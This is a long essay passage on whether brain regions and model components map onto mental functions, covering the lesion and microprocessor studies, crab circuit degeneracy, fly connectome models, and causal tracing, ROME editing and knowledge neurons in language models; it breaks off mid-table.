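Every subtraction begins with a list of mental functions, because researchers choose tasks to isolate one of them. In 2010 Poldrack imagined researchers in the 1860s using functional MRI to look for the faculties that phrenologists recognised, and argued that they would have found them. To locate destructiveness, for instance, they might have compared brain activity when people imagined smashing plates with activity when they imagined stacking them. The tasks differ in emotion, movement and much else, so some regions would respond more to smashing, probably consistently across laboratories, even though destructiveness is not a component of the mind.

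Repeating a study therefore shows that two tasks reliably differ, but not whether the difference is a single function. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* similarly complains that theories of cognition and the experiments based on them validate each other circularly. Modern lists of mental functions may well contain mistakes of this kind. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* collects terms from recent papers on the brain, including humour, religious belief, volition and spiritual transcendence, and asks whether each corresponds to an independent function.

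Researchers can discover that a mental category is wrong, but often from behaviour rather than brain scans. Vision scientists have traditionally grouped illusions by type, such as illusions of size. Ozkirli and colleagues point out that people who are highly susceptible to one size illusion are not especially susceptible to others, so probably no single process causes them all. Other researchers had reported that people with a smaller primary visual cortex experience stronger size illusions, but a later study could not reproduce the finding.

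### Three ways to respond

Philosophers call a list of the mind's functions a cognitive ontology. One response to the poor fit between mind and brain is to revise the list using brain data. The supposed word-form area, for example, also responds to pictures and to braille, so in 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed a more abstract label, sensorimotor integration, to cover all its known activities. The best argument for revision is Poldrack's thought experiment. If psychologists inherited their categories from ordinary language and could go on confirming them indefinitely, they need evidence from another source. But a label broad enough to cover everything a region does may no longer predict what the region will do next.

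The philosopher Michael Anderson expects revision to go much further. His theory of neural reuse holds that evolution usually produces a new capacity by combining existing brain parts in a new way. Reading must also rely on existing parts, because writing is too recent for evolution to have built a part for it. If he is right, there is no reason for any part to match a capacity that has a familiar name. Anderson describes each region by a profile of how often it is active across many kinds of task. The profile is accurate, but it resembles an intervening variable, because it summarises activity without explaining what the region contributes.

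Daniel Burnston, another philosopher, proposes describing tasks instead of mental faculties. Experimenters control tasks directly but only infer faculties. One visual area responds to motion in some tasks and to depth in others, and Burnston thinks neuroscientists can explain its part in each task without asking which is its real function. This approach avoids the mistake of assuming that every task reveals a hidden faculty, but it makes it harder to explain why results carry over from one task to another. For example, psychologists use a laboratory test of stopping a key press to study why some people can stop drinking after two glasses of wine and others cannot. There is no reason to expect the test to be informative about drinking unless the two situations share some capacity or process.

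Jerry Fodor defended the opposite view, that psychology should keep its own categories whatever the brain turns out to be like. His best argument was that different physical systems can have the same psychological organisation. In an analogy from Ozkirli and colleagues, Microsoft Word runs on both Windows and MacOS, and a user can learn how its commands work without knowing anything about either. A psychological category could therefore be essential for explaining behaviour without matching any single kind of brain part. Max Coltheart, who defended the dual-route theory of reading, took a related position at a 2005 workshop, where he questioned whether psychologists had so far learned anything about the mind from brain scans.

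Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver replied in 2011 that a functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism. If people read as the dual-route theory claims, for example, something in the brain must store the words and something must apply the rules. Evidence that the brain has no such parts would refute the theory, however well it predicted reading errors. Fodor's argument shows that many mechanisms could perform these functions, but a theory of human reading still requires that human readers have one of them. The reply is convincing for theories that posit parts, but has less force against an analysis like Cummins's recipe, in which the whole cook carries out every step. It also does not imply that today's scans are precise enough to test a theory of reading.

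### Why brain data cannot settle the list alone

*Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) identifies three obstacles to counting mental functions by counting mechanisms, which one might hope to do if mechanisms matter.

- **Operationalization.** Researchers can observe a capacity only through tasks, and have to decide which tasks measure it. In the stop-signal task, a person prepares to press a key and must hold back if a signal appears. In the Simon task, a person must press a button on the left for a stimulus on the right. Psychologists use both to measure response inhibition, but the Simon task might instead measure how people choose between responses.
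- **Abstraction.** Comparing the brain mechanisms for the two tasks seems to offer an answer, but no two mechanisms are identical in every detail. Lodestones and electromagnets are the same kind of thing to someone who wants to pick up nails, and different kinds to someone who wants to know how they became magnetic.
- **Boundaries.** Researchers must also decide what belongs to a mechanism. An electromagnet does not work without its power supply, which one could count as part of the magnet or as a background condition.

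To decide which details and parts are relevant, researchers have to know what capacity they are trying to explain, and this brings them back to the tasks. Francken and colleagues think researchers can make progress despite this circularity, because they can change the tasks. For example, memorising a list of words and recalling a childhood experience activate partly different regions, although psychologists use both to study remembering. A researcher could take this as a reason to split remembering in two, design new tasks that separate the two kinds better, and predict that some patients will lose only one of them. If no such patients turn up, the split was probably a mistake.

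### Are language and memory separate?

Piai, Madan and Francken (2025), in *Language and/or memory*, apply these problems to language and memory, two of psychology's oldest categories. Retrieving a word clearly uses memory in some sense, yet researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Evidence from individual patients supports this division, since some can retrieve words but not past events, and others can retrieve past events but not words.

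Memory and language separate less clearly in groups of patients. Three people with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus passed standard language tests but named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did. Patients with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that first attacks language, also did worse than healthy people on memory tests, including tests that used only images. Memory and language problems could occur together because the two abilities rely on the same part of the brain, or because the damage affected two neighbouring parts.

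We cannot settle the matter with scans either. Across many published studies, the activity maps for language and memory had a correlation of 0.37, so each accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. The brain's electrical rhythms are more alike for the two functions. When people retrieve a word or recognise something they have seen before, slow rhythms become stronger in the medial temporal lobe, and faster ones, between about 8 and 25 cycles per second, become weaker in lateral temporal and frontal regions. Piai and colleagues conclude at one point, "put strongly", that the neuronal infrastructure for the two kinds of retrieval is the same, but they later cite this statement as an example of confusing different kinds of relationship. Their caution is justified because weaker rhythms in that range, like activity in Broca's area, accompany many other activities, including movement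 and attention.

They also polled the audience at a 2024 workshop of neuropsychologists and neuroscientists. Most respondents thought that neither overlapping activity nor joint impairment was a good criterion for treating word retrieval and memory for events as one domain, although researchers rely on both kinds of evidence. Part of the trouble is that the question doesn't separate the claim that language depends on memory from the claim that language is a kind of memory. A patient's loss of both capacities might support the first claim without supporting the second.

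### Codes that recordings might never reveal

Ozkirli and colleagues suggest that some mappings may be too complex to discover, even with a correct list of functions and perfect recordings. They imagine an animal that lifts its right limb for a red patch and its left limb for a green one. Its brain has 60 neurons, each on or off, giving 2⁶⁰ possible patterns, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. A different pattern appears on each trial, and no smaller group of neurons is enough to tell the colours apart. Ozkirli and colleagues argue that researchers could record for as long as they liked and never find the rule.

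Anyone who thought of counting the active neurons would discover the most extreme version of such a code. Suppose that all patterns of the 60 neurons are equally common and that no group of 59 carries any information about the colour. Switching the remaining neuron on or off must then always change the colour that the pattern stands for. This works only if an odd number of active neurons means one colour and an even number means the other. It would also be a poor code for a brain, because a single misfiring neuron would make the animal lift the wrong limb.

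Other codes could be as hard to find as a cipher is to break. The mathematical argument for such barriers assumes that P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. The security of ciphers depends on a stronger assumption, because breaking them must be hard in typical cases, not only in the worst ones. Nobody has shown that brains use codes of this sort. The barrier also applies to learning a code by matching patterns to behaviour. A researcher who could trace every connection from the 60 neurons to the limbs could work out which limb any pattern would move, without guessing the rule from examples.

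## A microprocessor and a crab's stomach circuit

Someone who could trace every connection in a brain might predict everything it does and still not be able to explain how it works. To test whether neuroscientists' methods can explain how a system works, the computer scientist Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording tried them on an old computer chip, which people already understand. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that nobody can check such methods on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer.

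### Three video games as behaviours

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a study of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of real chips, photographed the silicon and traced the wires between its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The team's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram and complete recordings, and could interfere with any part.

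Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the adding using adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This is a functional analysis of the kind Cummins described, with a known physical part for each step. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this analysis the methods of neuroscience would recover.

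"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours. Each behaviour was the first 10 seconds after the game was switched on. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. If the chip then failed to draw the first frame of a game, they counted that game as lost.

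| Games lost | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip went on sale in 1975, six years before *Donkey Kong* came out, so its designers cannot have given it a part for that game. Yet by the usual reasoning about lesions, each of the 186 transistors in the last row is necessary for one game and not for the others, and one might call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. If others stop only *Space Invaders*, the two groups even form a double dissociation.

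The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. If a fault stops an adder from carrying a one from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, the chip will still get 7 for 3 + 4, but it will get 1 instead of 17 for 9 + 8. Only games that need this carry before their first frame will fail to start. The faulty part's function is to help with addition, whichever game is running. The label "Donkey Kong" only identifies the program that happened to expose the fault. If a fourth game needed the same carry, the transistor would no longer count as selective, although nothing about it would have changed.

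The other rows are hard to interpret too. A transistor whose lesion had no effect may still be essential later in a game. A transistor stuck "on" sends false signals, so a crash may result from those signals rather than from the loss of what the transistor normally does. Researchers who ablate parts of language models face a similar problem when they choose what to substitute for the missing activity.

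### What the other methods found

Neuroscientists often plot a tuning curve, which shows how strongly a neuron responds to each value of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording treated every switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted each transistor's rate of impulses against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They also took the part of the chip that contains three of the registers and ran an algorithm that sorts its transistors into types by their connections.

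Another method, Granger causality, tests whether adding one region's past activity improves a prediction of a second region's activity based on the second region's own past. The researchers applied it to activity averaged over several areas of the chip, much as an electrode in a brain records the combined signal of many cells. They also examined the rhythms in these averages and reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns that together approximate it.

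| Method | Result | The chip's real design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five examples shown is directly related to the brightness of the pixel |
| Wiring analysis | Several types of transistor | One physical type, used in different roles |
| Granger causality | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it does not affect them | Each affects the other |
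| Rhythms | Each area has its own | By-products of the computation |
| Six patterns | Some follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

The tuning probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game. If it clears its memory while a bright title screen is showing, for example, the transistors that clear memory will seem to respond to brightness.

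Some of the results were correct. The wiring analysis correctly picked out a group of transistors that hold stored values and two groups that mostly turn ones into zeros and zeros into ones. But someone who doesn't already know the chip's design can't tell the true results from the false ones. Granger causality correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits, but it also found communication between two parts of the decoder during *Donkey Kong*, when those parts actually work independently.

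### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording raise the objection that a chip is too unlike a brain, so a method that fails on a chip could still work on a brain. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved, and brains work far more slowly but do much more in parallel. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it is free of random noise, and experimenters can do anything to it. Brains also have parts that change what they do from moment to moment, and rhythms that might act as clocks.

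This is a good answer for tuning curves and Granger causality, which can mistake a correlation for a cause in any system. It is weaker for the lesions. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program on the cartridge, which is outside the processor, so lesioning the processor could not have revealed it. But an animal stores what it has learned in its brain. When Han, Josselyn and colleagues killed particular cells in mice, the mice largely lost one learned fear, so the function attributed to those cells was not false like that of the Donkey Kong transistor.

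Benster also points out, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, that most lesions to the chip either stop a game from starting or leave it running, while lesions to a brain often change behaviour slightly. In one study of larval zebrafish, researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons that were active during swimming. Some of the fish swam less vigorously, but fish swam more often after damage to one area thought to be important for swimming.

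A second objection is that games are badly chosen behaviours, because each one uses most of the chip's abilities at once. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but that neuroscientists can hardly ever find a behaviour that needs only one kind of computation. This is too pessimistic, since neuroscientists use localizers and subtraction to try to separate computations by comparing similar tasks, and Jonas and Kording tried neither. But both methods depend on choosing the right tasks, and an experimenter who thought of the chip's behaviour in terms of games would have compared one game with another.

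Benster suggests stimulating small groups of parts and recording their outputs. Someone who set the inputs of a few connected transistors to every combination of on and off would soon work out which logic gate they form, and could then go on to identify adders. In a brain, it would be hard to know where one module ends and the next begins, or whether the brain has such modules at all.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

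Jonas and Kording knew all the parts and tried to work out what they did. Neuroscientists more often record what a circuit does and try to infer the properties of its parts. A small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters is good for testing this inference because its connections are well mapped and its output is simple. It drives the muscles of the pylorus, the rear part of the stomach, in a three-phase rhythm. Pacemaker neurons fire a burst that inhibits two other kinds of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, the LP neuron rebounds and fires first, then the PY neurons fire. In lobsters the cycle takes about 1.5 seconds.

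Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the circuit as three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They had 5 versions of the pacemaker, 5 of LP and 6 of PY, which differed in the currents that flow through their membranes. Four of the synapses could have any of 5 strengths and the other three any of 6, from zero to a strength that almost completely controls the receiving neuron. The number of possible circuits is therefore

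5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them, which took several months, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

| Requirement | Circuits that meet it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the lobsters' normal range on 15 measures of timing | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed both tests had very different settings. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, all the settings that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. Under a stricter test, 633 circuits came within 10% of one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm on all 15 measures, and most of their synapses still varied over the whole range. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce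 completely different rhythms if their neurons differed.

A neuroscientist with a perfect recording of a normal rhythm could therefore rule out almost 98% of the circuits, but 452,516 would remain. This is degeneracy on a large scale. The output does not identify the settings, but it does support conclusions about what the remaining circuits have in common. The synapse from LP to PY was above the third-lowest of its six strengths in only 0.1% of them, so one could infer that it is weak in lobsters, as physiologists had already found.

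Degeneracy also makes it risky to average over animals. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two synapse strengths is about 100. One animal has strengths of 2 and 50, and another has 50 and 2. Their average strengths are 26 and 26, and a circuit with those strengths would not work because their product is 676. Lesion studies have a similar problem, because cutting a synapse does nothing in an animal where its strength is already zero but might stop the rhythm in another.

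The 2.2% does not measure how common working circuits are in nature, because Prinz and colleagues used only model neurons that already behaved like the real ones in isolation. Real circuits must also keep working when chemicals in the body alter their neurons and synapses, which could rule out many of the settings. Still, the measured membrane currents of the same neuron differ severalfold between real animals. A later paper, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, reports that 100 different models of the circuit with similar outputs tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons. The real circuit can also produce other rhythms under different chemical conditions. Kelso (2012), in *Multistability and metastability*, cites both kinds of finding as evidence against a one-to-one mapping between structure and function.

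### Predicting function from a fly's wiring

Circuits with the same connections can behave very differently, but recent models of the fruit fly *Drosophila* suggest that researchers can still learn a great deal about function from a wiring diagram if they also know something about the task. The models start from the fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons of the fly's brain. The voltage *v* of each model neuron follows

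dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T

where *V₀* is the resting voltage, *g* is the input from other neurons, and *T* sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and changes *g* in the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses. The change is positive or negative depending on which chemical the neuron is thought to release. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier work, leaving one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse.

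Researchers simulated activating a fly's sugar-tasting neurons and looked at a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. With the real wiring, the motor neuron fired strongly in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in 1 of 100 simulations.

Shiu and colleagues next used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, then activated each type in living flies with light. Of the 11 types the model predicted would work, 10 did, as did 4 of the other 95. The predictions were 95% correct, but predicting "no" for every type would have been 87% correct. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% were correct. The more informative figure is the 84% that were correct when this screen is excluded.

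One group of taste neurons seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model also predicted, surprisingly, that activating these neurons would discourage feeding, but that strong sugar would overcome the effect. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Some of the model's other predictions failed. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting an already active one appears to do nothing. The model also left out slower chemical signals, which one of the neurons it got wrong probably uses.

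In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of the task more directly. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's visual system, with about 1.5 million connections. Because all neurons of a type shared the same properties, the network had only 734 unknown values, such as how quickly a type responds and how strong its synapses are. The researchers set these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

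They trained 50 such networks and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of the 10 networks that did best on the task was right for all 32 cell types that experimenters had already classified as responding more to light or to dark. The networks also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. Accurate predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. Networks with the real wiring and random values could predict responses to light and dark but not to the direction of motion, and trained networks predicted activity poorly if they were built using only information about which cell types connect to which.

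### What the chip study lacked

The fly researchers began with a good idea of what their circuits do. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons respond to sugar and which move the proboscis, and Lappalainen and colleagues knew that the visual circuit detects motion. Jonas and Kording gave their methods no comparable information. They acknowledge that an investigator who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them.

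The fly studies also measured success differently, by whether a model could predict which neurons respond or matter. By that standard, the chip's wiring diagram was a complete success, because the simulator reproduces the activity of every transistor. But Jonas and Kording wanted to explain how the parts produce the computation, which a simulation alone doesn't do.

Lappalainen and colleagues did get such an explanation for the T4 cells. In their model, light on one side of a T4 cell's field of view excites it quickly, while light on the other side inhibits it after a delay. The cell responds to a bright edge that reaches the exciting side first, because the inhibition arrives too late to prevent the response. An edge moving the other way starts the inhibition early enough to cancel the excitation. Recordings from real flies are consistent with this account. Wiring may also suggest functions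 for less familiar cells. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) proposes that six cell types help the fly see shapes, a prediction for experimenters to test.

### One wiring diagram, several mechanisms

Even the wiring and the task together do not always determine a single mechanism. In real flies, T4c cells, a subtype of T4 cells, respond to upward motion. Lappalainen and colleagues found that T4c cells preferred upward motion in some of their 50 networks, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The first two groups did the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, silenced the output of all the T4 and T5 cells in these networks. This largely abolished motion detection on a set of test clips in 40 of the networks, but not in the other 10, which must have relied partly on other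 cells.

The same wiring can also learn a task that no fly performs. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with the connections of a whole fly brain and adjustable connection strengths. The network learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45, but this doesn't show that the fly's connections are for arithmetic.

Comparisons with shuffled wiring need care for a related reason. Researchers may adjust neurons' unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested this in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. Accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real connections from one set of cells than with shuffled ones, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only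 values compatible with measurements from flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring. At the values that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all, which must be a fault in the model because flies can learn. Other conclusions held however Liu tuned the model, including that learning improves when reward and punishment signals travel separately.

Dhawan cites 2025 work by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showing that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can. For example, in the networks where T4c cells preferred the wrong direction, two types of cell that feed into them, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter who recorded from either type could rule out those networks without recording from T4c.

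## Where a language model stores a fact

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must hold that fact somewhere in its weights, because the prompt does not supply it. Lashley searched for memories by destroying parts of rats' brains, but researchers studying a language model can change a single activation, see what happens and then restore it. In the best-known search of this kind, researchers found a likely location for such facts and a way to rewrite them there. The rewriting works, but its success turned out to be poor evidence that the facts are stored in that location.

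### Restoring one state at a time

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the state, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token separately, adds its own output.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which states matter for a fact. It is a form of activation patching and takes three runs:

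1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter records every state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" as they enter the network, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the noise again but resets one state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

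The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised it to 0.601, that state's effect would be 0.6. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer produces a map of these effects.

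Meng's team averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. At the subject's name, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

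Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored properties to its state, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same average pattern, with the same early and late sites, in all four models it examined.

### Rewriting the fact

Tracing changes activations, but a lasting memory must be in the weights. To test their proposal, Meng's team developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix of weights in one MLP. They treated this matrix, *W*, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key *k* is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject's name produces, and the value *Wk* is what the MLP adds to the state. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value *v\** that makes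 the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix to

W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where *k\** is the key for the Space Needle. Multiplying the new matrix by *k\** gives exactly *v\**. The matrix *C*, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually overlap and helps to protect other memories.

Suppose *C* is the identity matrix and can be ignored. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower's is (0, 1), the edit has no effect on the Eiffel Tower. A landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change.

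After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every test, and in 96.4% of tests with reworded prompts. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

The researchers also tried editing at other layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts. The argument is natural because, if a fact is in one place, rewriting that place should change whatever depends on the fact, and rewriting another place should at best make the model repeat a phrase.

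### Tracing does not predict where edits work

The agreement was between averages over many facts, and individual facts differ. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Many seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits with ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact traced to layer 18 should be harder to change at layer 6 than a fact traced to layer 6.

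At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer the researchers tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but tracing never accounted for more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which closely resembles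 tracing itself.

ROME works about as well at layer 6 whether or not tracing places the fact there, so its success is no evidence that the fact was there. Reverse inference from a brain scan is weak for a similar reason when the region is active in many other tasks. Hase's team suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng's team had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that the layer can hold the fact.

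Tracing could also be wrong about individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. The paper tested only a few facts, and the results tended to fall in the same broad region, but a stored fact should not move when someone rephrases the question. This noise may explain part of the missing correlation. It doesn't restore the original argument, because a method that can't locate a fact to within a few layers can't confirm that an edit hit the right layer.

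### Equally good edits in random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference on a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. For each head, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true answers from false ones using only that head's activity. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

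An existing method edits a head by adding a fixed pattern to its output. The pattern is based on the average difference between the head's activity on true and false answers. Editing the 16 selected heads this way made the model more truthful while keeping its answers informative. Wang and Veitch also edited 16 random sets of 16 heads, often with no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

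But the comparison was unfair, because the edits came from the same activity as the probes. A head with an inaccurate probe was also likely to get a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit to each set of heads by training it to make the model favor true answers over false ones. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as training with no restriction on which heads to change, but editing random sets often worked just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

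Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" that a location encodes a behaviour. Their experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and a general tendency to tell the truth may be easier than a single fact to change from many different locations. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Even so, anyone who claims to have located something by editing now needs to show that equally careful edits elsewhere fail.

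### Passing, storing and changing

Three questions about a fact in a language model can have different answers: where the model stores the fact, which parts of the model it passes through, and where a change would alter the output. Similarly, a letter written in Rome and sent to Oslo may pass through a sorting office in Munich, where someone could change what the recipient reads by swapping the letter.

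| Question | Suitable test | What success shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the information pass? | Restore an activation after corrupting the prompt | That state carries enough information to help recover the answer |
| Where does the model store it? | Erase some weights, then try many ways of recovering the fact | The model cannot produce the fact without those weights |
| Where does a change take effect? | Edit a part and look at the answer | That part can control the answer |

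Causal tracing addresses the first question and ROME the third. Neither shows that the model stores the fact in the weights that ROME changes.

Other evidence suggests that ROME leaves the old fact in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of weights in the edited layer that would undo many different edits when set to zero. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the same 10% of weights made the model rank the original answer above the new one again in 82% of the edits not used to choose those weights. In two other models, the figures were 79% and 68%. Zeroing the same weights for every fact cannot supply hundreds of different answers, so the original facts must have survived the edits.

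Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and that later attention heads give too much weight to this signal and too little to the original information. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also identifies particular attention heads as the source of cases where edited models return to the original fact. Benz and colleagues show that a model can process an edited fact very differently from the original. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", "South" becomes its leading candidate only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" leads from layer 24.

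The survival of the old facts does not show where they were stored, because ROME adjusts the layer's existing weights without replacing them. Some of the old information could remain in that layer as well as in others.

### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues had claimed, more specifically than Meng's team, that a handful of neurons express a particular fact. They called these knowledge neurons. To find them, they gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and added up how sensitive the probability of the right answer was to the neuron at each step. Setting the neurons with the highest totals to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other words.

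Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for the singular words *this* and *that* and another for the plural *these* and *those*. The method is therefore not specific to facts. Suppressing the neurons changed word probabilities but seldom changed the model's answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they do not count as knowledge.

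They also argue that someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada knows that Canada's capital is Ottawa, whereas ROME's edits often fail to carry over to the reversed statement. This is weaker evidence against the fact having a location, because a model might store the two directions separately. Meng's team had already noted that changing both requires two edits.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, looked for knowledge neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Neurons that store separate facts should differ from prompt to prompt, but eight neurons were each among the highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh compares these neurons to highway signs, which influence where drivers go without containing the destinations.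 His results cover only the last layer of a small model, where earlier layers have already done most of the processing, and he leaves open whether Dai's neurons in BERT store facts.

Neurons may also be the wrong units. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared them with features, which are patterns of activity that can extend across many neurons. In Google's Gemma-2 models, removing the single most active feature lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing the top neuron. But the most influential features came from the state after an MLP had added its output, so their large effect might show only that the information passes through that point.

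### The case for finer localisation

Where an edit is made might affect its quality, even if almost any layer can be edited. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected about 20 neurons per fact by how strongly each one pushed the model towards its current answer. They changed only the weights that carry those neurons' output. To test the selection, they made the same kind of edit to random neurons. They also checked whether each edit still worked when the prompt used another name for the subject.

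| Model | Success, selected neurons | Success, random neurons | With another name, selected | With another name, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 60.8% |
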